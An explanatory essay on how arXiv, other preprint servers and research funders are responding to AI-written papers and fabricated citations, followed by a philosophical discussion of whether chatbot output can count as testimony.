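On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced a stricter practice for computer science. *Attention Authors* (2025) states that arXiv will consider review articles and position papers only with proof that they have passed peer review at a journal or conference. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of reviews a month and complained that many were little more than annotated bibliographies. The Decoder points out that arXiv had never officially accepted either type of paper, but moderators had let in good ones at their discretion. Other fields may adopt the same practice if they receive similar numbers of these papers.

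Requiring proof of peer review saves moderators a lot of reading, but it does less to keep out fabricated citations, since many get past journals as well. Such proof shows that some experts thought the review article worth publishing, but it is very weak evidence that its references are real.

In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting a university email address as sufficient for a first submission. Newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). An endorser can recognise a hollow argument that an email check would miss. But the rule makes access depend on knowing an established author, which is hardest for people outside universities and those in countries with few arXiv authors.

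### The one-year ban

Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban on 14 May 2026 in a thread on X. arXiv bans authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a model generated. Examples include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to change a summary or a note telling the author to replace made-up numbers in a table with real ones (Dietterich, 2026). He argued that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

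The threshold for a ban is narrower than some reports implied. According to the thread, authors are responsible for every error, biased passage and misleading claim that a model puts into their paper, but they face a ban only when the text itself proves that nobody checked it. A false claim in fluent prose wouldn't meet that standard, and neither would a real paper cited for something it does not say. The Next Web similarly argues that the rule catches people who did not read their own papers but misses those who use a model to produce plausible errors or invented data.

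arXiv runs a detection algorithm over submissions to decide which ones need a closer look, and readers can file a complaint about a paper that has already appeared. The algorithm's verdict is not enough for a ban. A moderator has to document the problem and the section chair has to confirm it, Dietterich told 404 Media in an email quoted by Slashdot. He called it a one-strike rule and said that authors could appeal. This is a sounder use of a detector than the one at NeurIPS, where the chairs rejected papers on the strength of its scores.

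After the year ends, submissions must first be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference. Ars Technica (2026) described this requirement as permanent. But arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

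Tay notes that Dietterich announced the penalty on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, though he also explained it in an interview with *Nature*. arXiv presents the ban as enforcement of existing rules, and its policy on AI tools already made authors responsible for incorrect references. But the policy doesn't mention a ban, so an author could read it carefully and still not know what the penalty for a fabricated citation might be.

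### Objections to the ban

Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban because science has many rules and few ways to enforce them. She sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University supports the ban's purpose but doubts that arXiv can enforce it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Staff would have to judge each case and answer each appeal. If they pursued only a few cases, authors would have little reason to fear the penalty.

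Full enforcement would take a lot of work. Zhao's team estimated the number of fabricated citations on arXiv in August 2025. Even if each affected paper contained three, moderators would have to document more than 1,100 cases for that month, and a chair would have to confirm each one.

Sigurðsson has described a more modest aim for the ban. In a post quoted by the blog Economist Writing Every Day, he wrote that arXiv rejects the worst submissions before readers see them, and that the extra penalty is largely meant to stop the same people from trying repeatedly. The ban could do that even if arXiv missed most fabricated citations. It would do less against a paper mill that sells each manuscript to a different customer, since the mill loses nothing when a customer is banned.

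The blog's author worried about losing the right to post over an honest error that slipped through. Dietterich answers that the standard of proof is high. That standard works well for leftover chatbot remarks, which have almost no innocent explanation in a finished paper. References are harder to judge, because an author may have copied an invented one from Google Scholar, or checking software may have misread a real one. A single reference that nobody can find is weak evidence about how the authors worked. Ten of them, or one that combines a famous author with an impossible page range, would be much stronger evidence. Dietterich did not say in the thread how many would meet the standard.

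Replying to Dietterich's thread, mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked whether he would be banned if a stranger put his name on a generated paper. Sigurðsson later told CERN Courier that co-authors share responsibility only if they agreed to be listed. He said that adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the person's institution. In another reply, someone proposed that arXiv ask every co-author to confirm their authorship, which would prevent most such disputes.

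arXiv holds that anyone who agrees to be listed on a paper answers for all of it, including a faulty section they had no part in. It makes an exception for collaborations of thousands, where it would let the collaboration find and punish the member who posted the paper without clearance. The exception is sensible, but the reason for it also applies to smaller teams. A statistician who contributes one analysis to a five-person paper may be unable to vouch for its introduction. But the statistician could look up the references in an afternoon, and the threat of a ban is a good reason to do it.

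Another critic predicted that arXiv would punish unknown researchers and spare famous ones. Dietterich conceded that both the algorithm and the moderators might be biased, and invited researchers to study the question. Such a study would naturally start with figures on whom arXiv flags, bans and reinstates.

### Two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that moderators used to restrict only the rare person who submitted far more than anyone could write unaided. AI has removed that natural limit on output. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. Boboris calls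 the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Dietterich, by then chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks (Gault, 2026).

Prachee Avasthi, who campaigns for open science, turns this explanation against arXiv. If a few authors cause the trouble, Avasthi (2026) argues, arXiv should restrict those authors. The limit instead also affects a laboratory that finishes three papers at once and a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. Rejected submissions count towards it, so one moderator's doubtful decision can cost an author half of the month's allowance. (Avasthi discloses that Claude organised the post from her complaints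 and ideas, and that she then argued with it and revised the draft.)

The limit is also easy to get round because it applies only to the person who submits the paper. Co-authors can take turns submitting, as the astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do this just as well. A separate rule limits new versions of an existing paper to one per week after the fifth version.

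*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in the first month of the limit, 4.4% more than in September. Over the previous year, submissions had grown by an average of about 3.7% a month, from the 26,000 that Singh reports for September 2025. So the limit did not visibly slow the growth, though one month is too short to judge and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

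If Ginsparg is right that the surge comes mainly from new submitters, the limit should have little effect, because most of them probably send one or two papers and never reach it. The limit could still help by sharing out moderators' time more fairly, but the evidence for that would be shorter delays, which the monthly total doesn't measure.

Avasthi would prefer arXiv to handle the volume with automation. Authors could attach their data, code and a record of what AI tools did, and software could check whether the statistics follow from the data. Papers with these materials would move quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. The proposal suits experimental work better than theoretical papers, whose only evidence may be their argument. Sigurðsson said that arXiv has no shortage of possible tools. They are hard to test and deploy because they soon go out of date as models improve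 and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

### Rules at other archives

SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, has responded differently to the same pressure. It accepted 355 new papers in the 30 days to 16 February 2026, 37% above its 2025 pace. It has no tool for sorting papers by subject, so all of its moderators see every incoming paper. It now accepts only social science and requires the submitting author to link a public ORCID record (a researcher's permanent online identity). It also announced a 90-day pause on papers about AI itself, with exceptions for peer-reviewed papers and for empirical studies of AI in society. A rule based on subject is easy to apply, but it excludes careful papers on AI and does not screen papers on other subjects for quality.

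Preprints.org, which covers all fields, requires authors to describe in the methods section any use of AI to generate material, such as drafting paragraphs from notes. They do not need to mention using it to correct spelling.

AIBioTrXiv, an archive for AI-assisted biology, asks for the most detailed disclosure. Its *AI Use Policy* requires authors to state whether AI contributed to the central idea, the text, the code, the figures or the interpretation, and to describe how they checked the factual claims, the citations and the biological plausibility. The stock statements in journals omit that information. The archive still does not allow an AI tool to be an author, for the same reason as the journals.

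### Permanent without being certified

Preprint servers do not guarantee that their papers are correct, but posting a paper has lasting effects. Once arXiv announces a paper, it treats it as a permanent part of the scholarly record and considers removal requests only if the submitter had no legal right to license it. If a paper breaks other rules, arXiv can withdraw it or add a note to its entry. By then, other authors may have cited the paper and indexes may have copied its reference list, including any invented entries.

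Readers also give these papers more credit than light screening justifies. Richardson observes that in computer science and AI, arXiv has arguably taken over part of the role of journals and conferences, so having a complete paper there can itself confer status. Most fabricated citations still get past arXiv's moderators, but its new rules may lead readers to trust its papers even more. Someone who hears that newcomers need an endorsement, that review articles need peer review and that careless authors face a ban could reasonably conclude that whatever gets through is sound.

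Avasthi objects to arXiv's screening for a different reason: it asks for complete, polished work. She thinks a preprint server should also take negative results, single figures and analyses that led nowhere, and let authors decide when something is ready. Such fragments can save other researchers months of work. But her proposal depends on moderators being able to tell an honest fragment from a generated one, and a short, narrow paper gives them less to go on than a full one. An author sharing unfinished work could help by attaching the data behind it, so that readers could check the result without relying on how finished the paper looks.

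## What do research funders require?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, began limiting submissions one year before arXiv did. It also refuses applications largely written by AI. Most other large funders let applicants draft with AI as long as they take responsibility for the result.

### Rules for applicants

NIH (2025) changed its rules after some principal investigators, who lead research projects, used AI tools to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since 25 September 2025, it has accepted at most six applications a year from each investigator, not counting training and conference grants. It also does not consider an application the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" all or any section of it. Applicants may use AI only for "limited aspects" of the preparation or in specific circumstances.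 If NIH detects AI use after making an award, it may suspend or end the grant and withhold future ones. It may also refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by US health agencies.

NIH (2026) repeated these rules in May in a joint statement with ORI. Neither document defines "substantially developed", so researchers who plan a study themselves and have a model write up their notes cannot tell whether they have broken the rule. The statement also advises applicants to describe clearly how they used AI, but a candid description could give NIH grounds to refuse the application.

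The cap has not relieved reviewers. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for the January 2027 funding round, with more still to come. The previous record was 33,640. Most review panels now discuss only 30% to 35% of their applications, instead of about half. NIH had expected the cap to affect few researchers, and it does nothing about a large number of people who each submit one or two more applications than before. (Anyone searching for newer notices should know that NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as an executive order requires.)

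The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine, encourages applicants to say whether and how they used generative AI, and holds them responsible for the accuracy of the whole proposal (*Notice to Research Community*, 2023). It sets no limit on how much of a proposal a model may write.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, forbids applicants to generate an application or a section of one "without human involvement". This condition is much weaker than NIH's, since a little editing would seem to satisfy it. Under UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, applicants should disclose substantive uses, such as developing hypotheses or comparing sources, but need not disclose using it to translate or improve their English. These disclosures do not affect the assessment.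 Wellcome, a large British health charity, sets similar rules in its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, which lists faking citations as a misuse.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, accepts that researchers get help from AI or other people to generate ideas, search the literature and revise text, but it holds the author fully and solely responsible (ERC, 2023). It kept this position when it updated its statement in March 2026. Its president, Maria Leptin, called a ban on AI-written proposals "unpoliceable", according to Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation* (2024). In guidelines published that same week, the European Commission encourages researchers to use generative AI but warns of the risks to research integrity. The guidelines are recommendations, which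 institutes turn into their own rules. ISTA, a research institute in Austria, drew on them when it told its applicants that they are accountable for whatever AI contributes (ISTA, 2024).

### Rules for reviewers

Funders allow reviewers much less use of generative AI than they allow applicants. NIH has banned it from peer review since 2023, and NSF forbids reviewers to upload any part of a proposal to a tool it has not approved. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) gives two reasons for such rules. One is confidentiality, which a reviewer could protect by running a model on their own computer. The other is that reviewers may not delegate the evaluation, so they may not have even a local model summarise the proposal. They may ask a secure tool to expand their own bullet points into paragraphs, as long as it adds no new judgements, but they may not start from a review that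 a model drafted, however much they revise it.

The Australian Research Council (ARC) recently relaxed its rules slightly. According to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*, assessors may now use AI to correct the grammar and formatting of their reports and make them easier to read.

Confidentiality makes fabricated citations in grant proposals harder to catch. ERC reviewers are not allowed to enter a proposal's bibliography into an external AI search tool, which would be a quick way to look for such citations. Outside readers usually cannot see proposals, so they won't come across an invented reference by chance, the way Cabanac did in the dental paper. Funders could solve this by checking reference lists on their own secure systems.

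The table compares the rules. A dash marks a point that the sources named above do not cover.

| Funder | AI text in applications | Disclosure | Use by reviewers | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Not if AI substantially developed any section | Advised | Banned | Refusal; after an award, suspension, termination or referral to ORI |
| NSF | Allowed; applicant responsible | Encouraged | No uploading of proposals to unapproved tools | Misconduct rules; reviewers who upload proposals breach their confidentiality pledge |
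| UKRI | Allowed with human involvement | Expected for substantive use | Polishing language only | For proven misconduct: rejection, loss of funding, bans of any length |
| ERC | Allowed; author responsible | — | Polishing language and background searches | — |
| ARC | — | — | Polishing language and formatting only | Removal of the assessment |

### What an application shows about the applicant

Readers of a paper can ask whether the data support its results, but a grant application mostly describes work that nobody has done yet. Reviewers have to predict whether the applicant will do that work well, so they read the text partly as evidence about the person. If an application for a trial of Drug X explains how the team will deal with patients who drop out, the reviewers conclude that the applicant foresaw the problem. If a model supplied that passage, the plan may be just as good and every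 sentence correct, but the conclusion about the applicant is wrong.

A hypothetical example shows how much evidence reviewers could lose. Suppose that half of all applicants are strong, and that 80% of the strong ones but only 20% of the weak ones can write a convincing methods section unaided. A convincing section then raises the probability that its author is strong from 50% to 80%. If half of the weak applicants use a model that lets them write convincing sections as often as strong applicants do, the probability falls to about 62%. If all of them do, it returns to 50%, and the section no longer helps reviewers tell the two groups apart. Strong applicants who write every word themselves are also worse off, because their work no longer stands out.

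A counterargument is that funders should judge the plan, not who phrased it. The soundness of a trial design doesn't depend on who wrote it up, and applicants have long had help from colleagues and professional grant writers. UKRI points out that AI can reduce language barriers and support neurodivergent researchers, and it forbids assessors even to speculate about whether an applicant used AI.

This reply works when the model supplied only the wording. An applicant who designs a trial and has a model turn the notes into prose misleads nobody about the design, yet NIH's rule might exclude the application. The reply is weaker when the ideas came from the model. Research seldom goes to plan, so a grant pays for years of decisions that no application can specify. Applicants who cannot explain why they chose their method for handling dropouts will probably deal badly with later problems too.

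A generated application is no evidence that the applicant can notice when the model is wrong, and somebody still has to. This remains a problem even if reviewers should care about what the applicant and the model can do together. One could argue that they should, because the applicant will still have the model during the project, and that argument gets stronger as models improve.

Detection software does not help much here, because it responds to wording. It could flag an applicant who had a model write up their own design and miss one who took the design from a chatbot and rewrote it by hand. Interviews test the ideas directly, because an interviewer can ask why the applicant rejected an obvious alternative, but they cost too much to hold for every application and may favour fluent speakers. Since October 2026, UKRI has been adopting in-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk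 awards, and its policy bars applicants from using generative AI during these checks. UKRI also plans to run AI on past applications and compare its conclusions with the decisions people made.

### When a fabricated citation is research misconduct

US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research (CustomsMobile, *Research misconduct*, 2024). The definition therefore covers applications as well as papers, but excludes honest error. The regulation on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, sets three conditions for a finding of misconduct. The conduct must depart significantly from accepted practice in the field, the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the evidence must show that the allegation is more likely true than not.

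Fabrication means making up data or results, so an invented reference counts as fabrication only if it is data or a result. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, apply a federal definition of data as recorded facts that scientists accept as "necessary to validate research findings". Most citations do not meet this definition, because they give credit, supply background or justify a method. The exceptions are citations in literature reviews and bibliometric studies. On their view, if a systematic review reports that five of 100 articles mention a side effect, and a model invented all five, the review's author has fabricated data.

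Whether an error counts as misconduct also depends on the researcher's state of mind. A publisher's representative told Retraction Watch that the definition of misconduct "includes an element of intent", but recklessness is enough. In 2024, US health agencies defined recklessness as "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism", according to *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm thinks this definition may also make supervisors more accountable. Resnik and Hosseini argue that using a model's output without checking it is reckless, because everyone should know by now that models invent references. They concede that findings of misconduct based on recklessness alone have been rare.

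The rule does not define honest error. Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct* explains that ORI proposed "a mistake made in good faith" but dropped the wording after commenters called it unnecessary. Whether an error counts as honest will depend largely on what the researcher did. Someone who looked up 60 references and overlooked a false one has probably made an honest error, while someone who pasted in a chatbot's list unread has not. A researcher who asked a second chatbot to check the list falls in between. A researcher who had never heard that models invent references could hardly be indifferent to the risk, though this excuse becomes harder to believe every year. In May 2026 ORI published its *State of Mind Guidance* to help institutions judge such questions.

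ORI issued its guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. According to the consultancy Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, ORI now takes much the same position as Resnik and Hosseini, that an invented reference may be fabrication in a literature review but may fall outside the definition elsewhere. The joint statement in May had listed presenting non-existent references as real among the acts that could be data fabrication, without limiting this to literature reviews. Under the August guidance, committees should not base a finding on a detector alone. Disclosing AI use may help a researcher's defence but does not rule out a finding.

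On this reading, the author who generated references to support a finished article in *Disability Studies Quarterly* may have been reckless but probably did not fabricate data. The same would apply to an invented reference in the background section of most grant applications. NIH could still refuse the application under its own policy if AI had substantially developed that section.

Resnik and Hosseini expect the objection that they are stretching a definition written without chatbots in mind. They reply that they are applying its existing rationale to a new situation. Under their view, the same carelessness counts as misconduct in a review article but not in a laboratory study. The federal definition was never meant to cover all careless work, so this difference is less odd than it first seems.

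Spector-Bagdady worries in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* that generative AI may increase unintentional fabrication. Rules that depend on a person's state of mind handle this poorly, because false material does the same harm whether or not anyone was reckless.

Since December 2025, NSF's definition has covered research misconduct committed "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. A researcher therefore cannot escape a finding by arguing that an AI tool produced the fabricated material.

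ORI issues few findings of any kind, usually about ten a year. With two weeks left in 2025, it had issued only two that year, the fewest since at least 2006, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). Its first finding of 2026 was against Daniel Andrade, a former cancer researcher at the University of Oklahoma, for falsifying data in two grant applications. For three years, he may take part in federally funded research only under supervision, as Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI’s first finding of 2026* (2026) reports. The summaries of 2026 findings on ORI's news page mention no invented references. Cases involving invented references may be hard to prove, because the chat that produced a reference may be in a personal account or no longer exist.

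### What funders ask of the papers they pay for

NSF's recent rules on publications mostly concern access. Papers and their supporting data must be free to read from the day of publication, and researchers must justify any exception in their data management plan, according to UC Irvine's *National Science Foundation Policy Supplements*. UKRI's AI policy and the ERC's statements cover only applications and their assessment.

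NIH advises researchers to describe their use of AI in manuscripts and to confirm that their references are accurate. It refers them to their institutions and journals for what is acceptable, including whether to credit a tool as an author. It warns that it may look into papers generated completely by AI that may contain incorrect, misleading or copied information. Otherwise, a researcher with an NIH grant may publish a paper that a model largely drafted, if the journal allows it, although NIH would not consider an application written that way.

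This difference makes sense if an application has to show what the applicant can do and a paper has to show what the researchers found. But a fabricated citation does more lasting harm in a paper, because other researchers will read and cite it, and funders do less to prevent it there. NSF is well placed to do more because it already requires researchers to deposit their papers in its public archive at publication, as University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)* explains. It could run the reference lists through checking software, have a person check whatever the software flags, and ask the researchers to explain any cited works that can't be found before they receive another grant.

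## Can model output count as testimony?

Journals and funders hold people responsible for whatever a model contributes, and the ICMJE also forbids authors to cite model output as a primary source. That ban would be hard to defend if a chatbot's statement that "Drug X halves relapse" gave readers the same kind of reason to believe it as a pharmacologist's statement would. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's statement can do this, mostly because they disagree about why anyone's word is a reason for belief.

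### Why a speaker's word counts

On the assurance view, a pharmacologist who tells a colleague that Drug X halves relapse invites the colleague to trust her and guarantees the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives Edward Hinchman's definition, under which the hearer must recognise that the speaker intends to give the hearer a reason to believe the claim, intends the hearer to notice this intention, and intends the reason to come from the noticing. Supporters of the view deny that an assurance is a kind of evidence, because an assurance has to be intentional, while a fingerprint is evidence even if someone left it by accident. If testimony works like this, a program without intentions cannot testify, however accurate it is.

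Jennifer Lackey objected with the case of Evelyn, an eavesdropper who knows as much about the speaker as the intended hearer does and is just as good at judging what people tell her. Nobody has assured Evelyn of anything, yet she seems to have an equally good reason to believe the claim. Someone who reads a chatbot's reply in a paper is in much the same position, since the reply answered another person's question. If Evelyn's reason is as good as the hearer's, the missing assurance is not enough to discount the reply.

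Lackey also argued that people can learn from a speaker who does not believe what she says. In her example, a creationist teacher called Stella has read the textbooks on evolution and rejects them, but still teaches her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children seem to learn this from her, although she does not believe it and so does not know it. On Lackey's account, they can learn it because her statements are reliable.

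Hardwig, like some other philosophers, held that a hearer can gain knowledge from testimony only if the speaker has it. Stella is a counterexample to that rule, but not to his point that a chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence, since hers ends with the biologists behind the textbooks. A model's statement about Drug X might likewise go back to a trial through a paper in its training text. But Stella can point to the page in her textbook, whereas a model writing without search has no such record of where a sentence came from.

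Reliabilists hold that a hearer's justification for believing a statement depends on how reliably the processes behind it produce truths. Sanford Goldberg illustrates this with two versions of one story. Wilma has long known Fred to be a reliable speaker, and he tells her that Barney spent the day at a conference. In the first version, Fred knows this. In the second, he makes it up, which he has never done before, and it happens to be true. Wilma seems to gain knowledge only in the first version, though she does the same thing in both. Readers may be in the second situation when a respected author pastes in a chatbot's guess that turns out to be correct.

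### Whether readers need reasons of their own

Philosophers also disagree about what a hearer needs in order to learn from testimony. Reductionists hold that hearers need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. Young children are a problem for reductionists, because a three-year-old has no independent evidence that her parents are reliable but surely learns from them. Non-reductionists face a different problem. Suppose that aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but no reason to believe it either. Lackey proposes a compromise in which the speaker must be reliable and the hearer needs some positive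 reasons, though weaker ones than reductionists demand.

Reductionists and non-reductionists should reach nearly the same verdict on text that readers know to be model output. Any researcher who has heard about fabricated citations has a reason to doubt an unsupported statement from a chatbot, so even a non-reductionist would want something to outweigh that doubt. The doubt should shrink as models improve, but the leading models still make enough mistakes about what their sources show to justify it.

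It is also unclear whether the original argument for default trust applies to models. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid based it on human nature, arguing that people tend to tell the truth, tend to believe others and have some sense of when not to believe them. Models learn from text written by people with these tendencies. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model therefore "inherits artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than it preserves a claim's exact wording, who made it, where it came from or what would count against it. The errors described in earlier sections fit this prediction well. Models produce perfectly formatted references that lead to the wrong paper, and they report findings without their qualifications.

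The two sides disagree again when readers do not know that a model wrote the text. A non-reductionist would say readers may believe it by default, as they would believe any colleague. Authors who conceal their use of a model therefore gain trust for its output that readers would otherwise withhold.

### The case for AI testimony

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that the standard theories exclude machines by assumption. They require a testifier to have intentions, to be open to blame for false statements, and to be able to betray a hearer's trust rather than merely break down. Lackey counts a communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information or if a hearer reasonably takes it to do so. A chatbot's reply seems to meet the second condition, but Freiman points out that Lackey's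 theory still excludes chatbots because she also holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons.

His alternative is a new category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state a proposition or let the hearer infer one. An AI must generate it and an automatic process must deliver it, with no other person directly involved. Receiving it must feel to the hearer like receiving testimony from a human, which is a matter of degree. A defibrillator that tells its user to attach the pads fails the second condition, because a person composed the message in advance. So does a phone that reads out a text from someone's brother, because the testimony is the brother's. A health chatbot that looks up the latest count and replies that 2,414,347,324 vaccine doses have been given passes, because nobody thought of that sentence before the chatbot produced it.

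The category describes something real about how people learn from chatbots, but it provides no test for when they should believe one. Freiman's formal definition adds only that the proposition must be true. If the definition is meant to explain how a hearer gains knowledge, it is too broad, since a lucky guess at a journal's volume number would qualify. If it merely labels knowledge already gained in some other way, the question of reliability remains open. The third condition is odd for a similar reason, since a figure is no more likely to be right in a friendly chat window than in a table.

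AI-testimony would also be rare in published papers. When an author copies a chatbot's sentence into a manuscript and signs it, a person is directly involved in delivering the sentence, as the brother is when he sends his text. The category applies to output that a researcher reads directly from a chatbot, and perhaps to output that a paper quotes and attributes to a chatbot by name, but not to most of the model output that the word-frequency studies detected.

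Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, goes further, defending AI testimony and arguing that an intermediate category of "quasi-testimony" is unnecessary. The label matters less than whether a machine's statement can give hearers knowledge in the same way a person's does. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out an argument that it can, because a speaker's beliefs and intentions may make no difference to how hearers get knowledge from the words. This could hold even if the machine's statement were called a "quasi-assertion". But if an airport employee's announcement over a loudspeaker is an assertion, it is unclear why the same announcement from a computer would not be.

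Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", yet she accepts that a passenger who learns they are automated still has good grounds for believing them. This helps defenders of machine testimony only a little, because passengers can trust the announcements only on account of the railway company, which compiles the timetable, hears complaints when it is wrong and has good reason to correct it. No comparable organisation keeps a chatbot's statements about relapse up to date.

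Another argument starts from how people treat chatbots. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants from mere sources of information. A thermometer is a mere source. Its users check its calibration but do not argue with it or wonder whether it is honest. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people treat chatbots more like informants and concludes that this practice implicitly commits them to regarding the output as testimony of a kind. Researchers do challenge chatbots and accept their corrections, but people also plead with machines that cannot understand them, such as printers. The habit of treating chatbots as informants is therefore at most a reason to ask whether people should treat them that way.

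### Intentions and indifference to truth

Opponents reply that language models lack something essential to assertion. In a keynote, Schlangen (2025) argued that assertion requires personhood, which language models lack, so they produce only "loose talk". His slides also include the reverse argument, that if assertion requires personhood and models do assert, then models are persons. Few people would accept that conclusion, and anyone who rejects it but thinks models assert has to deny that assertion requires personhood.

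Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, offer a more specific test. To assert something, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement, because its function is only to continue text. Models fine-tuned to give correct answers may meet the first requirement but still fail the second. That requirement comes from assertion being a social practice with norms, so greater accuracy alone would never satisfy it. The test is useful because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model.

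Testimony may not require an intention to inform the eventual reader. Freiman notes that historians learn from private diaries whose writers never meant anyone to read them, and Lackey uses the example of Sylvia Plath's. But even a diary with no intended reader was written by someone who witnessed the life it describes. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) instead treats conversations with chatbots as make-believe. On this view, the outputs have meaning only within the pretence, yet they can still give people knowledge of the world. A person could then learn from a chatbot without supposing that it asserts anything, but the view leaves open which outputs to believe.

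The best-known attack is Hicks, Humphries and Slater's *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), which uses the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In that sense, a bullshitter need not misrepresent the facts, as a liar does, but necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise", or what he is up to (quoted in a Language Log post also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*). Hicks and colleagues argue that language models are indifferent to the truth of their outputs, and that "bullshit" is therefore a better word than "hallucination", which suggests that something has gone wrong only when the output is false. They distinguish soft bullshit, where the speaker does not intend to mislead anyone about their aims, from hard bullshit, where the speaker does. They hold that models produce at least the soft kind. The hard kind would require intentions, and a *Correction* (2024) restates that they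 are not confident chatbots have any.

If the argument is right, model output cannot be testimony even when it is true, because a true sentence from a speaker indifferent to truth is true by luck. But in *Output first*, Wyatt describes three objections by David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan. First, models trained for correctness seem to track the truth to some extent, so they aren't wholly indifferent to it. Second, comparing a model with a careless human speaker makes the model seem more human than it is, since the speaker could have cared and the model perhaps could not. Third, the argument applies equally to every output. "Bullshit" seems the right word when Wyatt asks ChatGPT for five articles on a theory of truth and none of them exists, but the wrong word for a report from Claude that finds real flaws in his draft.

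Wyatt therefore proposes to judge the output instead of the process. On his definition, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it advances none of the inquiry's aims. This definition sorts the two cases correctly, but it is of little use to someone deciding whether to believe a statement, because they would first have to find out whether the articles exist. Testimony is valuable precisely when the hearer has not yet checked, so how a statement was produced still matters.

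The first objection seems the strongest, because developers do reward correct answers and the leading models now seldom invent references. But part of the original complaint still holds, because common tests also reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue. Training of this kind favors correct answers but may do little to ensure that a model's confident tone is justified, and readers depend on that tone when they cannot check the facts.

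### Why chatbots are hard to judge

A reader who accepts that models can testify still has to decide when to believe them. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) examines five methods people use to judge claims they find online and argues that each works badly for chatbots.

Magnus argues that a chatbot's claims can't be trusted on authority, because it has only a model of discourse and no model of the world that the discourse describes. Fluent use of a field's language is also a poor sign that a chatbot's claims are reliable. In people, fluency tends to go with real knowledge, because one picks up some physics while learning to talk like a physicist, but a model can acquire the style alone. Checking whether an answer is plausible still exposes absurdities. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper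 and C. I. Lewis, which a reader can reject without knowing what the thesis is. But plausibility is weak evidence of truth, since a chatbot may word a guess in the same way as an established fact.

Calibration here means testing a source on what one already knows and then trusting it on the rest. This works with people because it would be a strange coincidence if someone's knowledge ran out exactly where one's own did. But a chatbot could give Magnus a good account of the broader debate about values in science and then invent the details of the thesis, which only a handful of papers discuss by name. The last method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. He argues that asking several chatbots adds little, and that anyone who also consults traditional sources might as well skip the chatbot.

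His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and some of his argument is now out of date. He objects that a model writing a literature review only imitates citations, when it should consult a library database, but many assistants now do consult one. He also concedes that a model trained only on moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, which weakens the claim that such systems can represent nothing but words. His argument about style is much less dated, and Ginsparg made the same complaint about submissions to arXiv.

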